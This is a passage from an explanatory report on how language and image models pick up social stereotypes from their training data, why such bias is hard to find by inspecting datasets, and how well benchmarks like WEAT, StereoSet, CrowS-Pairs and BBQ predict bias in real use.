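A comparison with the training text is more convincing. For each test item, Yahia and colleagues calculated the PMI between the group and the stereotyped word ("Italy" and "lazy") and subtracted the PMI between the group and the alternative ("Italy" and "diligent"). They counted two words as co-occurring if they appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own training data. They then tested whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype on items with larger differences, after adjusting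 for sentence length and word frequency. There was no such relationship before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was consistently positive on both tests and in both the Olmo and the Pythia model. It also held for most types of bias separately, so no single group or trait produced the whole result.

### Changing the pronouns

A correlation like this does not prove that the co-occurrences cause the bias. To test that, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, which takes a lot of computing. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, needed less because they restarted from a late checkpoint and repeated only the end of training. They could do this because they had kept the models' checkpoints and the exact order of the training text.

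Models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters repeated the last 7% of their training on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was also tested with the pronouns replaced for the last 21%. In a test of matching pronouns to occupations, every treated model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than its untreated version. The largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Scores on the gender items in CrowS-Pairs also fell, especially in the larger models, and general language ability was only slightly worse.

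Because everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change, but it is less clear what the models learned from them. A model that had become more likely to use "she" everywhere would also use fewer stereotyped pronouns for mechanics and builders, even if its links between particular jobs and genders hadn't changed. The treatment was also much more drastic than anything a developer is likely to do to a real dataset.

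The bias scores probably level off early in training because the data keep supplying the same associations, and the scores can still move if the data change. This would explain why changing the last 7% of training made a difference in the experiment, despite the finding that the model acquires its associations in the first few percent.

### Chance and the choice of data

Two training runs on identical data produce different models. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed. Final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. On items about physical appearance, they ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, but there are only 72 such items, so a net change in 14 accounts for the whole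 range. The seeds that scored closest to 50% on one test were not the closest on the other, so developers could not reduce bias by choosing a seed that happened to score well.

The researchers also compared 25 models of about 1 billion parameters that differed in their training data. Some training sets mixed two large collections, Dolma and DCLM, in different proportions. Others kept only the tenth of a collection that a quality classifier rated highest. The models' scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The table shows the overall scores for some of the models.

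| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma only | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 75% Dolma, 25% DCLM | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% Dolma, 50% DCLM | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 25% Dolma, 75% DCLM | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| DCLM only | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM, best tenth | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| Falcon+CC (another web collection) | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, best tenth | 59.8% | 63.7% |

On StereoSet, the mixture with 75% DCLM scored higher than either source alone. This fits the idea that merging sources can create associations that neither contains, as in the invented example of the crime archive and the lifestyle site. But the evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence intervals of the three scores overlap, and on CrowS-Pairs all the mixtures scored between their sources.

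The quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.9 points in DCLM, while StereoSet scores rose in both. Differences of this size could be due to chance, because each recipe was trained once in this comparison, and changing only the random seed had shifted the smaller Pythia models' scores by up to 3.9 points.

When the DCLM recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational, the resulting model scored 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 59.2% for a model trained on the unfiltered collection, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The StereoSet score fell by only two points. Educational text does not guarantee a low score, and a model trained on FineWeb's educational subset scored 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. The choice of data can affect bias, but nobody could have predicted most of these results from the names of the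 sources and filters.

### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training, which developers often hope will remove stereotypes, barely changed the small Olmo 2 model's overall CrowS-Pairs score, from 59.8% to 59.7%. Scores for some categories changed more. The score for race, for instance, fell from 60.0% to 56.3%, while the score for nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%.

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three small models, from the Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, before and after post-training. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the word that named the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal values one place at a time to see where this brought the preference back. The places where it did were much the same before and after post-training. Values from either version of a model also restored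 the preference in the other version about as well as that version's own values did.

The strength of the preferences changed modestly. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in Olmo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. The researchers measured nine changes, one each for gender, race and profession in each model. Only three were large enough to rule out chance, and all three were increases.

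Their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that developers need to act during pre-training to reduce bias effectively. None of their models had more than 13 billion parameters, and those whose internal workings they examined had 1 to 1.5 billion, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. Their main results also rely on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose sentence pairs other researchers have criticised. Both tests measure the probability a model assigns to a ready-made sentence, while post-training mostly aims to change what it writes in reply to a user. The researchers also tried a test with multiple-choice questions, but the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, so their low bias scores meant little.

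In stories written by one model, however, each stage of post-training made female characters more likely. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. They compared the model before post-training with the versions that came out of its three post-training stages. Relative to the original model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half the original model's characters had been women, the share after the third stage would be 76%.

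Part of the first jump may come from a change in the prompt. The original model could not follow requests, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue, but they gave the later versions a direct request. This change cannot explain the further increases, because all three later versions received the same request.

The two studies can be reconciled, because post-training made women more common across occupations, but the model still associated some jobs with women more than others, much as it had before. An earlier study, *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), found something similar. It searched the Dolma collection for 220 occupations, counted the gendered words in the same sentences, and compared the counts with the output of an older Olmo model. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary, the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data, and training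 it to follow instructions reduced the imbalance but preserved the stereotypes.

Word counts don't explain the shift towards women. In the example answers used for Olmo 3's post-training, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. A model that copied those associations would have written about more men. The later stages may have rewarded answers with female characters, but Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the data from those stages. In some hiring tests, models now also favour women, so this shift may matter outside fiction.

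### From captions to pictures

To find out whether image models learn in the same way, researchers need to know who appears in the training pictures, which captions often leave out. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in almost the whole dataset. Using software, they found 277 million figures in the 376 million pictures that were still online when they collected them. About 200 million figures remained after they discarded those too small to judge.

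There were too many people to label by hand, so the researchers had three AI models label a sample of 3 million figures as male, female, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 on which the models agreed (for some of the mixed cases, two out of three were enough) and used these to train a classifier, which then labelled the rest. It matched the agreed labels 97% of the time and scored 95% and 90% on two outside datasets. They labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, with 87% accuracy. All the labels are software classifications of a person's appearance, which may differ from how that person identifies.

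About 42% of the figures were men and 35% were women, with the rest mixed or unclear. More than half had no clear race or ethnicity. White people made up about 28% of all figures, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

The researchers then took images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared the people in them with the people in the whole dataset. The share of men was 57% higher. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times its normal level, and the share of Black people was 51% higher. The shares of Southeast Asian, Latino and South Asian people were 13 to 20% higher, while the shares of White and East Asian people were 22% lower.

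A picture with a crime word in its caption could show a victim, a judge or an actor rather than someone who committed a crime. A model that learns from pairs of pictures and captions may still associate the word with the kind of face that appears beside it.

### How much of the bias co-occurrence explains

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the dataset with the models. They used a list of thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,261 that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the share of its pictures that showed women, leaving out those that showed both genders or neither. They then measured whether CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. They also generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion and counted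 the women.

Words that appeared with women in the dataset also leaned female in the models. The researchers summarised the relationship with R², which measures how well a straight line through the data predicts the differences between words:

R² = 1 − (variation the line misses / total variation)

For CLIP, the R² between direct co-occurrence and gender bias was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used for the comparison. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The researchers conclude that direct co-occurrence explains 60 to 70% of the gender bias in these models. The equivalent analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

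The 60 to 70% figure measures how well the data predict which words lean more female than others. It does not measure how far the models lean overall. If a model doubled every gap in its data, R² would still be 1, because a straight line would fit perfectly. The figure is also a correlation, so it does not mean that rebalancing the dataset would remove two-thirds of the bias.

Some of the unexplained variation is probably measurement error. R² was highest when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, which suggests that unfamiliar pictures weaken the measured relationship. The labels also contain mistakes, and the versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, which the researchers only expected to be similar to LAION-400M.

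Indirect associations may account for more of the bias. For example, a dataset might have few captions with "welder", but many in which "factory" and "helmet" appear with men. A model that links welders with factories and helmets could then draw welders as men, even if it had seen few welders. Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct links and left indirect ones to future work. The relationship between bias in the data and bias in the model may also not be linear. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is another source of bias. It comes from OpenAI's version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures it has not published.

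### Do models exaggerate their data?

Amplification is another possible explanation for the unexplained part, but as the example of engineers showed, much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion comes from comparing requests with captions that are worded differently.

Seshadri and colleagues removed that difference by using the training captions themselves as requests. Average amplification was then only 0.7 points, partly because many captions state the person's gender, and the model followed those captions 98% of the time. Among captions that did not mention gender, amplification was only 2.1 points. The model therefore came close to reproducing the proportions in its data when it received the kind of text it was trained on.

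When a request gives few details, the model has to fill in more. Training captions with the word "president" included presidents of companies, charities and sports clubs, but when Seshadri and colleagues asked for "the face of a president", the model mostly drew heads of state. This narrowed the meaning of the word, and the gender balance changed with it. Amplification also varied with the wording of the request. Even when the researchers compared their requests only with similarly worded captions that named no gender, it was 1.1 points for requests for a photo of someone's face but 8.7 points for a "portrait photo". Their corrections do not explain that remaining gap, so some of the amplification may be real.

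Language models show a related puzzle. If they learned gender bias only from words that co-occur with one gender, sentences without such words should produce none. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tested this on 28 models. They gave every word a score,

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he"),

and kept only sentences in which every word scored close to zero. In the invented dataset, "nurse" would score 2.58 − (−1) = 3.58 and fail. They then compared each sentence with a copy that had the other pronoun, and counted the model as neutral if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

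The models were neutral on only 9 to 41% of these sentences. Of the 28 models, 22 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the same sentence with "she". The models consistently favoured the male version of sentences from two existing tests about occupations.

Part of this result may be explained by the fact that PMI corrects for how common each pronoun is, while training a model to predict the next word does not. In the invented dataset, "he" is 1.5 times as common as "she", so a word with a score of zero would still appear with "he" 1.5 times as often as with "she". If "he" were twice as common, a model that reproduced the data perfectly would fail the test on sentences with no gendered associations. Combinations of words could also matter, since two words that are neutral separately may form a phrase that people mostly use about men. In either case, removing gendered words would not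 make a model neutral. Consistent with this, when Belem and colleagues set a stricter limit on the scores of individual words, the share of neutral results hardly changed.

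## Why is it hard to find the bias by inspecting the data?

If models learn many of their stereotypes from co-occurrence, developers can sometimes find those stereotypes in the data before training, but they need to suspect a particular association already and have the whole dataset to count it in. The datasets are too large to read, most leading developers keep theirs private, and a stereotype may come from thousands of sentences that nobody would object to. Even a developer who measures an association precisely can't tell from the measurement how it will affect a finished product's output.

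### Too much to read

The training data of the largest Olmo 2 model contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, according to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 25,000 years to finish. People can therefore read only samples, which miss rare content. Suppose one document in 10,000 links a particular nationality with crime. The dataset would contain about 320,000 such documents, but a person who read 1,000 random documents would have a 90% chance of seeing none of them.

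Computers can go through an entire dataset. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a set of tools for counting and searching. The software counts by dividing a dataset among many processors and adding up their results, and it searches using an index that lists the documents in which each word appears. Running 22 analyses on C4 took about 47 hours on one large rented machine and cost roughly $443, not including the search index.

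The dataset's size alone doesn't prevent counting, but somebody has to decide what to count. The search tool also finds only exact words, so a search for "lazy" would miss a page that calls the same people "work-shy".

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can inspect only the data they can obtain. The Allen Institute publishes the data for its Olmo models, but most leading developers publish only descriptions of theirs. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both described the training data very briefly, much as they had for earlier models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

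By then, the EU's AI Act already required more. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Enforcement began a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives discrimination as one reason for the rule. Companies that build products on a model could use the summary to judge how diverse the model's training data are and take precautions.

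The template requires little information that would help them do this. Developers must name the main public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies). They do not have to disclose how much came from each source, and they report the total amount of text or images only as one of three very broad ranges. The European Commission left out the exact mixture to protect trade secrets. In the earlier example of merged sources, the false link between men and crime depended on the mixture, so even a complete summary would not reveal the link.

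Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five published by 12 January 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. A week after that date, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, had found 39 summaries. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), none of the developers had named the specific websites they crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without saying which of its releases they had used, so nobody could look up the pages.

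AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, each graded from A+ to F, and 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
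| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades reflect the group's own reading of the law, and much of its criticism concerns copyright, so a high grade does not mean that a summary contains much information about stereotypes. Some summaries also cover several versions of a model, which may differ. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, applies to that model and every later release of it.

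### Losing track of where a passage came from

Even with the full dataset, researchers may not know where a passage came from. Only five of the ten datasets that Elazar and colleagues examined had web addresses they could analyse, and an address may reveal little about the author. Almost 6% of the captions in the English part of LAION-5B were for pictures stored by Shopify, a company that hosts online shops, and the domain name does not show which shop wrote them. In another 33,142 cases, the address was just the word "UNLIKELY", probably because of a software error.

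Merging datasets makes it harder to trace where a document came from. RedPajama, an open dataset that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model, shares half of its distinct documents with C4. Someone who found a stereotype in one of those documents could not tell from the text which part of the merged dataset had supplied it. Comparing texts can also miss that one dataset was made from another. peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, is a cleaned version of S2ORC, but the two share no identical documents because the cleaning changed the formatting.

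A sentence about a violent immigrant could come from a novel, a court report or a partisan website, and it can serve a different purpose in each. If most such sentences come from one website, that website's share of the training data may explain the association between immigrants and violence, but nobody can check this without a record of where the sentences came from.

### When software does the labelling

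Counting a word is easier than judging whether a sentence is hostile. Elazar and colleagues looked for toxic documents with a word list and with a classifier. The list flagged 0.01% of C4 and the classifier 5.75%. The first figure is low partly because C4's developers had already filtered the dataset with a similar list. In peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, the list flagged 17.0% of documents and the classifier 9.6%. The word list therefore ranked scientific papers as the most toxic of the ten datasets, which is hard to believe, since papers are long and many probably use the listed words in a clinical sense.

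The method can change whether the measured tone is positive or negative. Elazar and colleagues scored whole sentences about different groups and found that the tone was neutral or slightly positive for most groups, although sentences about Black people were more negative in every dataset. An earlier study of one of the same datasets had found a slightly negative tone for most groups, probably because it scored only the words that appeared most often near mentions of each group.

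Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM developed a more careful method in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025). They searched more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl for 97 words that can describe groups, such as "Asian", "blind" and "rural". One classifier checked whether the word referred to people, as in "Asian visitors" but not "Asian cuisine". A second labelled the sentence's attitude towards the group as positive, neutral or negative. Both classifiers were small models trained to reproduce the judgements of Mixtral, a larger language model.

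To check the first step, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The small model and Mixtral had an average kappa of 0.59, which means they agreed on about 80% of cases if they would agree half the time by chance. People who labelled a small set of the groups agreed with one another, and with the models, about as well (0.56 to 0.70). The software was therefore nearly as reliable as a person, but people often disagreed about whether a word referred to a group at all. The attitude classifier scored 0.91 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, but its answers were checked against those of Mixtral models. The score therefore measures how well the classifier imitated Mixtral, not whether people would agree with it.

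Udagawa and colleagues then looked for words that appeared unusually often with one group. With frequency alone, the top words for Arabs were mostly places and nationalities, such as "Lebanon" and "Palestinian". They got more informative results by adding the attitude of the sentence. Their score for a word w, a group a and an attitude r amounts to

min[ p(w | a) / average of p(w | a) across comparable groups, 3 × p(r | w, a) ]

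The first term is high if the word appears more often with this group than with others. The second is high if sentences containing both the word and the group usually express that attitude (the 3 reflects the three possible attitudes). The score is the smaller of the two terms, so a word scores well only if both are high. The top negative words for Arabs included "terrorist", "assaults" and "bomb", and the top positive ones included "generosity" and "hospitality".

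For 53 nationalities, the researchers checked the results against a published list of common stereotypes. The 500 highest-scoring words for each nationality included 47% of the listed negative stereotypes, compared with 25% when they used frequency alone. The method still missed more than half, and a person would have to pick out the stereotypes it did find from hundreds of other words.

Such labels can easily mislead. White people had the highest share of negative sentences of any racial or ethnic group, at more than 20%, but this doesn't mean that web pages are most hostile to them. The method detects only people whose race the writer mentions, and English-language writers often leave out that somebody is White unless race is part of the story. One sentence counted as negative reported an attack by three White men who made racist comments. An article praising a White astronaut would probably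 not use the word "White", so the method would miss it.

### Harmless sentences that add up

A filter can remove a sentence that insults a whole group, but Udagawa and colleagues point out that biased data may contain no such sentences. Their example is a news report about people protesting against racist white police officers. The report may be accurate and worth keeping, but, as with the caption "woman cooking dinner", enough similar examples could still teach a model a stereotype, here that White people are racist.

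Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, tried to measure what each document contributes. They asked how much a bias score B would change if they removed a document and trained again:

influence = B(trained on everything) − B(trained without the document)

Retraining for every document would take far too long, so they estimated the result mathematically. They worked with word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Their main embeddings came from 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The bias score measured whether science words were closer than arts words to male terms:

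B = [average g(science words) − average g(arts words)] / standard deviation of g

Here g is a word's average similarity to male terms minus its average similarity to female terms. The score was 1.14 before they removed any articles. To check their estimates, they removed sets of articles, retrained, and compared the actual scores with the predicted ones. The two matched almost perfectly (R² was at least 0.985).

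Few of the articles that raised the bias score most were obviously sexist. Most were about male scientists and engineers, and they included obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences. Articles that lowered the score included interviews with female doctors and scientists. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words, so a search for the test words would have missed them.

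Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias score, partly because of how the test works. The score depends on a few dozen words, and a handful of articles can easily shift the rare ones, such as "astronomy" and "hers". The reversal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that bias is concentrated in a few articles. Removing a typical article changed the score by less than the random difference between two training runs.

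### Tracing what a model writes

Researchers can also start with something a model has written and look for its source in the training data. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built for Olmo models, finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones and displays up to ten documents containing each one. It uses a sorted index of the training text, so it can look up a phrase without scanning everything. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

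OLMoTrace works well for tracing borrowed phrases. In a Tolkien-style story, for example, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. But Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer. The system is especially poorly suited to tracing stereotypes because they tend to appear in ordinary phrases, which it filters out. If a model writes "the nurse picked up her bag", the phrase might match many pages or none, and neither result would explain why the model wrote "her".

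Small changes in wording also break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 points lower than another method's, on a 100-point scale. A synonym would likewise break a match in ordinary prose.

Influence estimates do not need matching words, but they are much harder to make for language models than for word embeddings. The usual formula is

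influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training passage and q is the text to explain. ∇L is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to change its error on a text fastest, and H describes how that error curves as the parameters move. A passage scores highly if learning from it would also have improved the model's prediction of q. H is too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

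Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these approximations in *Under the Influence*, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, trained again and kept the cases in which the new model failed. In those cases the removed sentences were known to matter, so a good influence estimate should rank them highly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the sentences ranked highest by the influence estimates contained the fact. Many of the others were related to the fact but did not state it, such as sentences mentioning Paris but not France.

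The results for facts are probably the most relevant to stereotypes, since facts and stereotypes both link one thing with another. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts for which there was enough text. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts but still got about 400 right, perhaps by inferring them from related text. Deleting the obvious sentences about a stereotype could likewise leave much of it in place.

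Sindlinger and colleagues did not test social bias, and far larger models may behave differently. They also note that estimates based on removing one passage can miss the combined effect of many passages, which is probably the source of most stereotypes. Researchers can plant a bias themselves so that they know which examples an estimate should identify. *f-INE* (2025) added 50 slanted answers about each of several people or other subjects to a clean set of training examples. One answer described Joe Biden's diplomacy and then cited critics who suspected it was more about optics. Planted examples like these are much easier to find than the source of a stereotype in trillions of words.

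### What counting can predict

Counting still predicts part of a model's bias when the data are open. Yahia and colleagues found that word counts predicted which stereotypes a language model preferred. In LAION-400M, co-occurrence explained 60 to 70% of the gender bias in image models. Brunet and colleagues measured bias in the *New York Times* from raw co-occurrence counts and from the trained embeddings. Across 2,000 random sets of words, the count-based measure explained 72.5% of the variation in the embedding-based measure.

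The counts were much worse at identifying the documents responsible. In a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles, removing the ten articles selected using counts lowered the bias score by 4%, while removing the ten selected using influence estimates lowered it by 40%. A developer could therefore learn from counts that a dataset is biased in one direction without learning which pages cause the bias.

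Counts for individual words can also fail to predict what a model does with them. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines systems that translate speech and have to choose a masculine or feminine form for words such as job titles. None of the systems closely followed the gender each term had most often in the training data. Their choices reflected the overall excess of masculine forms in the data more than the counts for each term.

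Counting also finds only the associations that someone thinks to look for. The 97 words in the IBM study included none for age, marital status or political belief, so the study could not have found a stereotype about old people. The researchers also did not train a model on the text they had labelled, so it is unclear which of the associations they found a model would learn.

### From an association to a harm

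Suppose a developer could see all the data and found that "engineer" appears mostly with men. The effect of this association would depend on the model's task. If the model were translating a sentence into a language with separate words for male and female engineers, the association might determine which word it chose. It might have no effect on a summary of a report that called the engineer "she" throughout, because the report already gives the engineer's gender.

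In decisions about people, the effect also depends on how many people score near the cutoff. Suppose a model rates job applicants out of 100, the association takes 2 points off a woman's score, and an employer interviews everyone who gets at least 70. A woman then loses an interview because of the bias only if her score would otherwise have been at least 70 but below 72. One employer may have 1 such woman among 100 female applicants, while another, whose applicants are more closely matched, has 25. The data and the model are the same, but the second employer wrongly rejects 25 times as many women.

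Later training can even shift a model in the opposite direction from the data used in that training. Post-training made female characters more common in Olmo 3's stories, although the example answers used in post-training showed most of the occupations mainly with men.

The people who could count the associations in the training data often do not know how others will use the model. A developer might find that its data link Arabs with terrorism, but not know whether a customer will use the model to suggest recipes or to decide which posts a social network removes. The social network knows that a mistake could silence Arab users, but it usually cannot see the training data, so it would have to test the model on the kinds of posts its users write to find out whether this happens.

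## Do bias tests before release predict what happens in use?

Bias tests sometimes predict how a model will behave in use, mostly when the test closely resembles that use. Researchers who compared test scores with behavior in use found strong links in a few settings and none in many others. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model will treat people fairly when it writes stories or moderates posts, and a bad score doesn't show which uses will be biased.

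### Four common tests

Four tests appear throughout this research. They measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What it compares | Example | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | Distances between words in an embedding | Are "physician" and "secretary" equally close to male and female words? | No difference |
| StereoSet | Probabilities of two traits for one group | People in Italy are "lazy" or "diligent" | Neither preferred overall |
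| CrowS-Pairs | Probabilities of a sentence about two groups | People who live in "trailer parks" or "mansions" are alcoholics | Neither preferred overall |
| BBQ | Answers to questions about two people | Which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough? | "Can't be determined" |

WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, is the only one of the four that ignores what a model writes or predicts. It works on word embeddings and uses the same formula as the bias score that Brunet and colleagues calculated from *New York Times* articles. If s is a word's average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words, and T₁ and T₂ are two sets of words, such as typically male and typically female jobs, then

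WEAT = [average s in T₁ − average s in T₂] / standard deviation of s across both sets

Suppose s is 0.20 for "physician", 0.30 for "carpenter", −0.10 for "nurse" and −0.20 for "secretary". The first two values average 0.25, the last two average −0.15, and the standard deviation of all four is 0.21, so the score is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If all four values were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and the score would still be 1.9. A high score therefore means that the two sets of jobs separate cleanly, but the gap between them may be tiny.

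WEAT was first used to show that embeddings contain associations psychologists had already found in people. Researchers later used it to predict bias in models, a change that Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". Its word lists also work poorly in translation. In the Spanish version, most of the nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, and embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender closer together even when no stereotype links them.

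In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two tests about pronouns, and found that it was often unclear which stereotype an item was about or why it was harmful. A model may also prefer one sentence for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. In the CrowS-Pairs item about alcoholics, "trailer parks" and "mansions" differ not only in the wealth of the people who live there but also in how often writers use the words and in what kinds of text. The Olmo 2 results showed that even an untrained model can score well away from 50%.

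BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, avoids some of these problems because its questions have right answers. Half of them are ambiguous because they leave out the information needed to answer, and the other half supply it, so a model can't do well just by refusing to guess. Google and Anthropic both used BBQ to test models they released in 2023. But GPT-4, released the same year, answered 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly, according to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. With so few errors left, those questions are of little use for comparing good models. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Bias in Language Models* that few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths.

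### From word embeddings to working systems

Much early research on bias tried to improve embeddings, on the assumption that this would make the systems built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption on systems for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and systems for detecting hate speech in tweets.

The researchers made many versions of each set of embeddings, with more or less bias, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then built a system on each version and checked whether the WEAT scores rose and fell with the system's bias, such as a tendency to miss more abuse aimed at women than at men.

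In coreference resolution, the two measures were moderately correlated when the embeddings were made with word2vec, but not with fastText. In English hate speech detection, they had no overall relationship. WEAT scores and the gap in missed abuse tended to rise together when the researchers moved the words within the embeddings, but one tended to rise as the other fell when they changed the training text. Spanish hate speech detection also showed no overall positive correlation, whether for bias against women or migrants.

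The systems could differ in bias even before anyone adjusted the embeddings. With fastText, the share of flagged tweets that were really abuse was 10 percentage points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. Both sets of embeddings came from the same kind of Twitter data, so the choice of embedding method reversed the direction of the bias.

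Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the comparison had been unfair to WEAT. One of WEAT's standard word lists links boys with maths and girls with the arts, while the coreference sentences were about physicians and secretaries. They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of embeddings and also calculated WEAT with words from each task's data. The table shows the range of correlations they found, where 1 means the two measures rank the embeddings identically and 0 means no relationship.

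| Words used for WEAT | Gender bias in coreference | Gender bias in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the task's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

Matching the words made WEAT a good predictor of bias in coreference but barely helped with hate speech. Racial bias in hate speech detection was no easier to predict, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.24 for the matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest that WEAT predicts poorly here because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. The coreference sentences depend on a few job titles and pronouns, which are what WEAT measures, while a hate speech detector has to classify a whole message.

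Even the strong correlation has limits. A coreference system built on embeddings with a WEAT score of zero was still less accurate on sentences that went against stereotypes, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who relied on the WEAT score would have thought the problem was solved. The coreference sentences also come from WinoBias, a set that researchers wrote to detect gender bias. The high correlation shows that one bias test can predict another, but not that it can predict what happens to people who use a product.

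### How the choice of test data changes the answer

Matching also matters for newer models. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied language models that guess people's occupations from short biographies. They measured compression, which is how easily another program can recover a person's gender from the model's internal representation of a text. They checked whether models with higher compression were also more biased in guessing occupations.

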